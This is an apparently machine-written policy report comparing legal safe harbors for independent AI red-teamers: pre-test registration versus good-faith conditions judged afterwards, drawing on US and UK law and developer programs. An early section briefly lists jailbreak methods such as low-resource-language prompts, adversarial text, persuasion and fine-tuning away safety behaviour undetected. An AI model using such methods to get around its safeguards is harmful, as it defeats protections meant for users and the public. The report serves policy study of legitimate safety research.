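# Legal protection for AI red-teaming: registration before testing or good-faith conditions judged afterwards

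## What AI red-teamers risk and the two ways to protect them

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unwanted behavior. Companies do much of it themselves before they release a product, but this report is about the testing that outsiders do after release. A researcher here is anyone outside the company, with or without an institution or credentials. Researchers typically open an ordinary account and try to make the system behave in these ways. The company that makes or runs the system (the developer) may close the account and may also sue, and in some cases a prosecutor could bring charges.

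Most proposals to protect AI red-teaming offer a safe harbor, a rule or promise that shields conduct from legal action or penalties if it meets stated conditions. They differ on when someone should check those conditions. Registration requires researchers to enroll or file a plan before testing, while good-faith conditions let them test first and have their purpose, care and disclosure judged later if a dispute arises. Both designs have a longer history in computer security than in AI, so much of the evidence comes from that field and does not always carry over.

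### Why testing breaks the rules

Testing whether a model will refuse to write malware requires asking it for malware. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that had already exposed flaws in released models. Some researchers wrote forbidden requests in languages for which the model had little training data. Others used text engineered to defeat the safeguards, or plain persuasion. Still others used the developer's own customization service to train away the safety behavior without being detected.

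A developer's usage policy generally forbids customers from prompting the model for undesirable outputs, including many that are legal, and the terms of service make a breach of the policy a breach of contract. A tester may send the same prompt as a fraudster and break the same clause. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often said they supported independent research without stating when a test would comply with the policy.

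The review covered seven developers. Several had safe harbors for traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized account access, but these mostly left out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) and hateful or abusive output. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the same review, still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Company policies change quickly, so both documents are better evidence of the problem than of any company's current terms.

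### Four risks, and who can remove them

An AI company can suspend a researcher's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. In the case they describe most fully, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Only the developer can readily remove this risk, by promising not to penalize accounts used for good-faith testing. This promise is called a technical safe harbor. A researcher who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine has no account to lose, which helps explain why so much testing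 focused on Meta's downloadable Llama models.

The contract claim comes from the same terms of service. Midjourney's terms warned that if a user's knowing infringement cost the company money, it would collect that money from the user. A developer can waive its own terms for research as part of a legal safe harbor, which protects against lawsuits or prosecution. The safe harbor doesn't prevent account suspension unless the developer makes a separate commitment.

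Two federal statutes expose red-teamers to heavier civil claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, punishes access to a computer without authorization and lets the injured party sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. It is unsettled whether tricking a model with words amounts to either, and the clearest precedents that Longpre and colleagues offer concern ordinary security researchers. Their one AI example is OpenAI's response to the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, in which it alleged that the newspaper's probing of the model had been hacking. Researchers can seek exemptions from Section 1201, which are granted every three years, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one for AI trustworthiness research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre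 (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that an exemption would not affect liability under the CFAA anyway.

A developer can give up its own claims under both statutes by declaring the testing authorized and promising not to sue. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published standard wording for this in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research as authorized, waives conflicting terms to a limited extent, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. The wording covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a cloud host or business customer can still sue if a test reaches its system.

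Developers do not control whether testers are prosecuted. Many CFAA violations are crimes, and so are willful violations of Section 1201 for commercial gain. A developer's written permission would still help the defense in a CFAA case, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the tester lacked authorization despite that permission. But permission does not bind the prosecutor, and it does not help when the output itself is illegal. For example, a tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by doing so. Arkansas's law on such material has an exception for adversarial testing, but according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, these state exceptions do not protect testers from stricter federal law. Only the legislature can remove the criminal risk for certain, though prosecutors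 can reduce it by policy, as the Justice Department did for good-faith security research in 2022.

### What authorization means

Most anti-hacking offenses depend on whether the person had authorization, meaning permission to access the computer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the plaintiff in a civil CFAA claim must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

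A tester with a paid account has permission to use the model, but not to enter prompts the provider forbids. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on this point. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. That favors a tester who only types a forbidden prompt. But the Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a system off limits without a technical barrier.

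Researchers face more legal risk once the developer has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is therefore unauthorized access. By the same reasoning, a banned red-teamer who opens a second account to finish an experiment may turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim.

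On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit again interpreted the CFAA when it vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity under the statute in March. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can buy goods on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not. The statute applies to a person who gains access, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person." According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, by which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies in civil CFAA cases too, because the statute's words have the same meaning in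 civil and criminal cases, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution.

The decision helps red-teamers by confirming that this court will not readily extend a hacking statute to new technology. But it also treats whoever directs a tool as the one who legally accesses the system, so a researcher who sets an automated agent to attack a model should expect to answer for what the agent does. The ruling is preliminary and based on particular facts, and Cooley notes that a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker connects directly to the target, could lead to a different result. The ruling also does not weaken the terms of service. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) includes the footnote in which the judges preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its private terms with users.

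### The two designs and their variants

Registration can cover a person or a project. Status registration enrolls researchers, usually based on their identity, affiliation or qualifications, and covers whatever they then do within the rules. Project registration covers a filed plan that specifies the system, the methods and perhaps the dates. Either way, researchers know before they start whether the protection applies.

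Good-faith conditions usually appear in a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organization's published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. Under a typical version, which Longpre and colleagues drafted for AI, researchers must test only the listed systems, report problems promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who comes across other people's data must stop, report it and delete all copies. The draft extends the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research from security flaws to any behavior that the usage policy forbids.

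Proposals vary along two axes, what somebody checks and who does the checking.

| Who checks | The person | The plan | The conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Researcher access program | Clearance for a proposed test | Company safe harbor that the company interprets |
| Independent body | University vouches for its researchers | Outside panel reviews proposals | Outside panel hears appeals against suspension |
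| State | Agency keeps a register of testers | Agency accepts filed plans | Prosecutors follow a charging policy |
| Court | – | – | Judge or jury weighs a defense |

Who decides whether a researcher is protected can matter as much as when they decide. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors based on good faith but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had it, so researchers depended on the goodwill of the company whose flaws they were exposing. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Registration has the same weakness when the developer runs it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression, based on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who test AI, that knowing OpenAI employees improves access to that company's programs. They add that researchers without connections may hear nothing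 back from a developer. A court is independent, but it rules only after somebody has sued or charged the researcher.

The comparison uses three more terms. The burden of proof determines who must prove a fact, such as good faith, and how convincingly. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. For example, a statute could presume that a registered researcher acted in good faith. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful and useful work because they fear legal or other penalties.

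### Immunity is not access

A safe harbor protects people who test systems they can already access. It does not give them a right to use a model that the developer has withheld or restricted, or to see the internal data that some tests need. A researcher who has permission to use a restricted model may also have no immunity for anything outside the terms of that permission.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, shows the difference. It would have the National Security Agency run a subsidized test-bed where "qualified independent expert participants", among others, could examine frontier models before release. The agency would set the terms of use and could limit publication to protect classified or proprietary information. The test-bed provisions contain no legal protection for someone who tests the same model from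 a personal account after release.

### The law in 2026

State legislatures have written most of the new American law on advanced AI, and they have aimed it at developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states, four of which are already law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. None creates an offense for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model. The review focuses on people who use a model to test other systems, which is related to red-teaming the model itself but not the same.

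Disclose.io infers that the bills create an indirect risk. Developers with a documented duty to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give developers no reason to ask first whether the user has authorization. Red-teamers would plausibly be refused for the same reason, since their requests look at least as suspicious.

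The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is the partial exception. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test therefore falls outside the definition, and Disclose.io recommends the wording to other drafters. But the definition applies only in a section on whistleblowing by developers' employees, and it helps only testers who already have authorization, which the uninvited tester of a chatbot lacks.

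Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. The most prominent House proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, provides for licensed auditors and protects whistleblowers, but its table of contents has no heading for outside researchers. In July its sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a rival draft under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers may pay these evaluators to carry out required assessments. As reported, the draft offers no protection to outside researchers, such as a graduate student who finds a jailbreak.

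The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a social media bill, is the nearest thing to a federal safe harbor for researchers. It would protect journalists and researchers from platforms' lawsuits over collecting public information for public-interest work, on conditions that include taking reasonable steps to protect privacy. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill covers services that have at least 50 million monthly US users, host user-created content, and mainly serve user interaction and advertising. That probably excludes most AI models, and a chatbot's replies to one user are not public information anyway. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress in 2024 to extend an earlier version to generative AI. The current version dates from December 1, 2025, and Congress Docket's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) records no action since it was referred to committee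 that day.

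## The case for registering before testing

Researchers who rely on good-faith conditions learn whether their work qualifies only when someone challenges it. By then, the developer may have closed their account, and they may be paying a lawyer. Supporters of registration want to settle as much as possible before testing begins. They can point to four advantages: certainty, accountability, a way to recognize testers while they work, and a check before any irreversible harm.

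### What an early check can do

Legal certainty matters most to people who answer to somebody else. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a researcher whose company works with British police recalls telling a senior officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups say that nobody can build a business, get professional insurance or instruct colleagues on the basis of such an informal assurance. They were discussing ordinary security work and wanted a statutory defense rather than a register, but their complaint applies to any protection that depends on how an official later views a researcher's motives. A university lawyer deciding whether to approve a jailbreaking study would rather rely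 on a permit than try to predict how a court would rule.

Registration also gives the developer or the state somebody to hold responsible. If an anonymous account extracts working malware from a model and then stops responding, the developer can close the account but can't find out where the malware went. The developer can ask a registered tester where it went, and whoever runs the register can remove a tester who refuses to answer. This penalty is useful because it is much milder than prosecution, so an agency might be willing to use it.

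The third advantage of registration comes while the test is running. A tester's prompts can look just like a fraudster's, but a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers can leave them alone and concentrate on the rest. A later finding of good faith comes too late if the developer has already suspended the account and cut the experiment short. Police can also mistake researchers for criminals. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the Belfast security consultant Simon Whittaker describes how officers came to his door because of a mistaken link between his research and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. A register might have given them an early reason to doubt the link, though they would still have needed to check, since registered people can commit crimes too.

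Finally, a court can punish a careless tester but can't undo the damage. This argument carries little weight when a researcher persuades a chatbot to insult them, because the harm is trivial and ends with the conversation. It is much stronger when the test itself creates something dangerous or illegal, or when an automated attack could affect systems that other people rely on.

These advantages call for different kinds of register. To make testers accountable and recognizable, an agency needs little more than a verified name and contact details. To prevent irreversible harm, someone has to look at what the tester plans to do, which is closer to the pre-registration of projects that Longpre and colleagues discuss than to a list of approved people. The schemes that governments and developers have proposed or built mostly check the person or organization.

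### Accredited people: the UK plan

The United Kingdom has come closest to making a researcher's status a condition of legal protection. Its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and security researchers have complained for years that it covers much of their ordinary work. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry campaign to reform the Act, reports in *Latest News* that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities. This would be a protection written into law that researchers could raise in court if prosecuted.

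Jarvis gave the government's reasons in a February 2026 written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Any change had to be proportionate, adapt to new techniques, leave the police able to act against cyber criminals and include "strong safeguards to prevent misuse."

The government did not spell out those safeguards. The conditions below come from people briefed on the plan, who spoke to The Record in May 2026, and the proposal may have changed since then.

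Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defense. The Council is the only body that can award chartered status to security professionals, as other bodies do for accountants and engineers. Officials said about 300 people held the accreditation, or about 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector.

The true share of researchers is probably smaller. The 300 may include non-British people, and the count of the sector's workforce leaves out many of the hobbyists and academics who also find flaws. But accreditation brought no such legal benefit at the time of that figure, and more people would presumably apply if it did. Even ten times as many would be only about 4% of the workforce.

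The defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, which means probing them from outside to see what they expose. Commercial platforms such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside British jurisdiction. Other standard practices, such as entering an attacker's servers to study an ongoing campaign, would remain crimes.

Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. The rationale is that an intruder usually does more damage by exploiting a flaw than by noticing it. But researchers could not then confirm that the flaw was real, or work out how serious it was and whether anyone could exploit it. System owners routinely ask for proof before they act, so professionals told The Record that reports made under this rule would be nearly worthless.

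Accredited researchers would have to carry out the tests themselves and could not direct others to do so. The protection attaches to a person, and without this rule a firm could hire one accredited professional to cover a roomful of unaccredited staff. But the rule conflicts with how security firms operate, because senior people normally supervise junior colleagues and, increasingly, automated tools.

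The plan offers less certainty than researchers might expect from a register. Accreditation settles who the researcher is, but a court would still have to decide, after a prosecution had begun, whether the researcher only scanned, stopped in time and did the work personally. The defense would protect an accredited researcher from conviction but not from a police investigation or a charge. To provide certainty, a scheme would have to authorize the work in advance, so that it was not an offense.

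This defense would also do very little for AI red-teaming. Asking a chatbot for malware is not scanning, so the defense would not apply even if a court treated a jailbreak as unauthorized access. The duty to stop is especially unsuited to AI because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A researcher who stops at the first success can't tell the developer how often the safeguard fails.

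Some of the people briefed on the plan told The Record they suspected it was meant mainly to deal with the state's own legal exposure, rather than to help researchers. They said the government had acknowledged in meetings that the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency replied that its activities comply with the law, but declined to say how many of its staff hold chartered status.

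### Which bill carries the defense

Two pieces of legislation with similar names are easy to confuse here. The National Security (State Threats) Act received Royal Assent on July 8, 2026, according to MI5 (2026), the domestic security service. It does not appear to contain the defense. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain each clause of the bill as it left the House of Commons on June 18. The bill lets a minister designate bodies involved in hostile activity for a foreign power and makes it an offense to support or assist them. No clause deals with the Computer Misuse Act, and MI5 describes the finished Act as being about state threats and their proxies.

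The reform belongs to a separate National Security Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. According to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*, the government had not yet published a draft and planned to introduce the bill later in the year. In July, the government's position was still that the reform would come through that bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*.

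Supporters of reform have also tried to use a third measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly imposes security duties on organizations. In February 2026, MPs debated two clauses that would have updated the Computer Misuse Act, but the sponsors withdrew them after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans.

In the House of Lords, Baroness Northover tabled an amendment that would give the UK Cyber Security Council a statutory role in accrediting professionals who work for regulated organizations (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). The amendment would strengthen the body on which the reported defense depends, but it contains no defense. The bill was still awaiting a major vote in mid-November (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

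Until Parliament passes the reform, a chartered researcher has no special defense under the Computer Misuse Act. Members of the Lords also tried to add one to the Crime and Policing Bill but withdrew their amendments. That bill became law with a different protection for testers that, unlike the proposed defense, concerns AI.

### Named testers where the output is a crime

A developer's permission can't make it lawful to produce child sexual abuse imagery, because the law prohibits the image itself. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that in 1994 the British Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A separate offense from 2009 covers some images that are clearly not photographs, such as cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, says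 AI images increasingly fall between these two categories, so it can be unclear which offense applies.

The only conclusive way for a safety tester to show that a model will produce a child sexual abuse image is to get it to produce one, which means creating illegal material. Developers can be criminally liable for creating and possessing these images even when they are testing for safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). Most good-faith conditions center on careful handling and prompt disclosure, which do not change what the tester has made.

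The UK government chose to name testers in advance, whereas Arkansas wrote an exception for adversarial testing that courts apply afterwards. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK's amendment of November 2025 gave the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary power to designate AI developers and charities as authorized testers. One example it gave was the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to get child abuse images removed from the internet. Authorized testers could examine models before release so that developers could fix faults before the public had access, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The foundation's own figures gave the proposal some urgency, rising from five images of children aged two or under in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

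The protection works in stages:

1. Parliament gives ministers a power to make regulations.
2. The regulations set out which tests are allowed and create defenses to the relevant offenses.
3. A minister authorizes a particular organization.
4. That organization can then create or hold the material for testing, within the terms of its authorization.

The Crime and Policing Bill has received Royal Assent, as Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that the Act includes the "Technology Testing Defence." But the factsheet describes it as a delegated power, so passing the Act did not authorize anyone to test. An organization that started testing relying on the Act alone would commit the same offenses as before.

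The Act also creates an offense concerning AI models that generate child abuse images, and the testing power is meant to let approved organizations possess such models too. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), which contains the offense for England and Wales, is marked "prospective" in the official text, meaning it had not yet come into force when that version was published.

All four arguments for registration apply here. The organization needs to know that its staff won't be prosecuted, the material has to stay with known holders, the police need to distinguish a tester's collection from an offender's, and nobody can repair the harm if the images leak. Few organizations would want to do this work, so a short list of registered testers excludes fewer people than it would in other fields.

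The scheme still leaves gaps. Ministers designate organizations, so an independent researcher who suspects a popular image model has this flaw can report the suspicion but not safely confirm it. And because the authorization covers only criminal law, a developer could presumably still suspend an authorized charity's account.

### Vetting by the developer

Developers can recognize testers without waiting for a legislature, and the largest ones have started to do so for cybersecurity. Their models block or limit many requests that look like hacking, which also obstructs legitimate security work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, relaxes some of these limits for vetted users. At launch, individuals had to verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI kept its most permissive models for a smaller,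 invited group. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly takes applications from security professionals whose work includes vulnerability research, penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems) and red-teaming.

These programs are good at identifying testers during testing, because the company that checks applicants also controls the safeguards and the accounts. They do much less to reduce testers' legal risk, because acceptance changes what the model will do for a user but is not a promise not to sue. OpenAI said at launch that vetted users must still follow its usage policies and terms.

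Vetting could help a researcher in a dispute with the developer, since a company that has approved a use of its model would struggle to call that use unauthorized. It does not permit the researcher to attack anyone else's system, such as a bank's website, and it does not bind prosecutors.

The programs are also mainly for people who use a model to test other software. Someone accepted for that purpose who then probes the model for racist output or advice on making weapons is doing something the vetting did not cover. HackerOne's safe harbor wording, by contrast, offers legal protection without requiring researchers to join a program first. A red-teamer who wants a working account as well as legal protection needs both program membership and the safe harbor.

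Unlike the state schemes, developer vetting also lets the company choose its own critics. Even if it chooses fairly, rejected applicants have no obvious place to appeal and can't easily tell whether the company saw them as a security risk or a likely critic.

### The act or the person

The main objection to status registration is that the law should judge what people do, not who they are. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the British government, raised this objection to the UK plan. She praised officials for engaging with researchers, but told The Record that tying protection to professional roles or certificates would impede research, make skills harder to develop and favor big companies. She said it would "criminalise the individual, not the act." Other experts called the accreditation requirement "pay to play."

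Suppose a chartered professional and a student scan the same server on the same day with the same software, and both report what they find. Under the reported plan, only the professional has a defense, although the server's owner has no reason to prefer one scan to the other. A certificate is only a guess about how its holder will behave, and in this case their actual behavior can be judged. The Labour Party seemed to accept something like this view in opposition, when it proposed a public-interest defense for hackers that Parliament did not pass.

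The Home Office did not address this point in its reply. A spokesperson said the government recognized the importance of cybersecurity professionals, the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security", and the government would keep working with the industry as it refined the proposal. The government also reportedly worries that a broad defense would shelter criminals. That would be a reason for strict conditions, but it doesn't explain why accreditation should be one of them.

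The law often judges the person as well as the act. It bars unlicensed people from performing surgery, even if they happen to be skilled, because waiting until the operation to find out would endanger the patient. Licensing makes sense when mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, and when outsiders can't assess the work in time. The objection to judging testers as well as their tests is therefore strongest where AI testing least meets these conditions.

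By that standard, the UK plan has its priorities backwards, because it requires the strictest credentials for scanning, which is among the least harmful things a security researcher does, and gives no protection for riskier work where an expert's judgment might matter. The scheme for abuse imagery applies its strict check to the dangerous work. Most AI red-teaming through an ordinary account is closer to scanning. The tester sees text or an image the model should not have produced, and the harm usually depends on what the tester does with it next.

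Ellis's objection is also stronger against accreditation than against registration in general. A register that accepted anyone who gave a verified name and a contact address would still make testers accountable and help developers recognize them. The student could join it as easily as the chartered professional. It would not show that testers were competent, and it would still exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a developer's former employee.

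## The case for judging good faith afterwards

Good-faith conditions would protect both the student and the chartered professional, without prior approval from anyone, if they scanned the server carefully and reported what they found. Supporters also want to stop a company from choosing who tests it.

### Projects instead of people

The argument came to AI from research on social media. Alex Abdo and four co-authors made it in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), a white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. One of their examples is Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that two New York University researchers used to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed it to share the ads they saw. Facebook's terms forbid automated data collection without permission, and in 2020 the company told the researchers to stop.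 After they refused, it suspended their accounts, which also cut off their access to the data tools it offered to outsiders. The institute was not neutral in that dispute, because it represented the researchers.

Abdo and colleagues drafted a statute that would block lawsuits and criminal charges over collecting certain information from a platform. To qualify, a research project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the researchers could not use the information for anything else. They would also have to take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and avoid materially burdening the platform's operation.

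Anyone who met these conditions could rely on the statute. Abdo and colleagues chose not to limit it to researchers and journalists because people without formal credentials do much of the useful work, and because both terms are hard to define. They also thought that letting a platform or the government define them would undermine the protection, and that a narrow definition might violate the First Amendment. These reasons also apply to AI, except for the constitutional one, which is specific to the United States. The artist who caught Midjourney reproducing copyrighted images would probably not have met an official definition of an AI researcher.

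Judging the project also makes it possible to deny protection to someone who starts honestly and later sells the data. That person would have looked like any other applicant at registration.

Facebook rejected a similar idea in 2018, when the institute asked it to write an exception into its terms. The company said it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. Abdo and colleagues reply that the law already makes such distinctions, for instance when it lets medical researchers use sensitive health records. But medical researchers often need a review board's approval before they begin, so the example shows that the law can make the distinction, but not that it can do so afterwards.

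Senators copied the institute's text almost word for word into an early draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The draft required researchers to get National Science Foundation approval for their project before they could obtain data from a platform's own records, but it required no advance approval for immunity when they collected information themselves.

Longpre and colleagues adopted the argument for AI in 2024. They point out that AI developers have even more control over outsiders than social media companies do. Many social media posts are public, but the best-known AI models require an account and show their answers only to the user.

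### The Justice Department's test

Federal prosecutors already have a rule of this kind in *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, whose current version dates from May 2022. Under this policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so. The policy defines such research by its purpose, the care taken and the use of the findings.

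The policy requires the researcher to access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. Its example of bad faith is a person who looks for security holes to extort the owner. Read literally, "solely" is a strict test, since a graduate student who tests a system usually also wants to complete a thesis. A sensible prosecutor would probably distinguish the student's testing from the reasons for it.

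The researcher must also design the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public. Because this condition applies to the design, an accident does not automatically end the protection. A red-teamer could meet it by using invented personal data and never running the malware that a model produces.

Finally, the findings must serve "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of their users. This is looser than "solely" and allows secondary benefits, such as an academic publication or a consultant's reputation.

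These elements support judging the research afterwards. A registrar could assess the precautions in a plan, but would have to rely on the researcher's promises about following them and handling the findings. A prosecutor who reviews the case later can look at what the researcher did.

The definition fits AI imperfectly because it covers only security flaws. A model that reveals one customer's conversations to another plainly has a security flaw, but a model that writes racist jokes may not. HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI systems. In January 2026 Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

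Red-teamers may get more help from another part of the policy, which applies whatever their motives. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. This includes services, such as most chatbots, that anyone can join without human approval, whether free or paid. The defendant must also have crossed a boundary set in the computer's code or configuration. A tester who types forbidden prompts into their own account is therefore unlikely to face a federal CFAA charge of this kind.

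As in *Power Ventures*, the tester's legal position changes once the company clearly tells them to stop. A tester who continues after that has to rely on the good-faith definition.

The policy guides prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Prosecutors must still consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. The policy does not affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a developer could still sue a researcher whom prosecutors had decided not to charge.

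### The copyright exemption

The Department of Justice took its definition of good-faith security research from copyright law. In 2021 the Register of Copyrights recommended that definition for the exemption that lets security researchers break technical locks without violating DMCA Section 1201. Researchers first won the exemption in 2015, and it has been renewed since.

The exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's system with the owner's or operator's permission. It works well for someone who takes apart the software in their own car. But someone who tests a chatbot is usually using the developer's servers, so the exemption doesn't cover them unless they have permission.

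AI researchers therefore sought their own exemption. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety, and HackerOne cites his recommendation in support of its own AI wording. The Office refused in 2024. It concluded that an exemption would not solve researchers' difficulties, because these came from the companies' control over their platforms rather than from Section 1201.

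The refusal was only a partial defeat, because the Office also found that common techniques, such as jailbreak prompts, do not by themselves violate Section 1201. On that reading, researchers who use only those techniques do not need an exemption. A court could still disagree, and the finding does not cover a researcher who combines prompting with breaking a technical lock, such as encryption. AI researchers could ask for an exemption again in the round that opened in 2026.

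### What a developer would promise

In the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the developer undertakes not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its vulnerability disclosure policy. It makes four specific promises:

- It will not bring a DMCA claim over bypassing technical protections on the covered services.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
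- It will waive any terms of service or usage rules that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If somebody else takes legal action against the researcher, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The last promise gives the researcher a useful witness if others bring claims, but it does not make the researcher immune from those claims. The draft leaves account suspension to a separate technical safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues urge governments to create their own safe harbors for red-teaming that may produce illegal content.

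In return, researchers accept the duties described in the first section on scope, reporting and other people's data. They must also avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for its users. These duties apply regardless of who the researcher is, and for most of them, account logs, emails and dates can show afterwards whether the researcher complied.

Researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it, so a developer can't keep it secret indefinitely by failing to fix it. Under the May 2026 terms of Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of security flaws, researchers instead had to wait for the company's written confirmation before disclosing anything. The terms themselves set no deadline for that confirmation.

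A fixed period sets when researchers may publish but not how much. How much they publish matters more for a jailbreak than for many software bugs, because the developer may not be able to fix a jailbreak completely and a published prompt is easy to copy. Longpre and colleagues report wide disagreement among AI researchers over whether to release findings, methods or the prompts themselves. Some researchers share their results only with close contacts.

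The draft also does not let the developer make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues instead expect researchers to be able to justify their actions in court.

In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" but said it would generally presume good faith if researchers followed its policy and guidelines. That presumption helps in ordinary cases, although Anthropic still decides whether researchers complied.

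### HackerOne's contract language

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* puts much of this draft into wording that a company can adopt through a setting on its HackerOne page. Its definition of good-faith research resembles the Justice Department's, with two changes that matter for AI. It drops the word "solely", so a second motive is less likely to disqualify a researcher. It also covers not just security flaws but any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would include the racist jokes.

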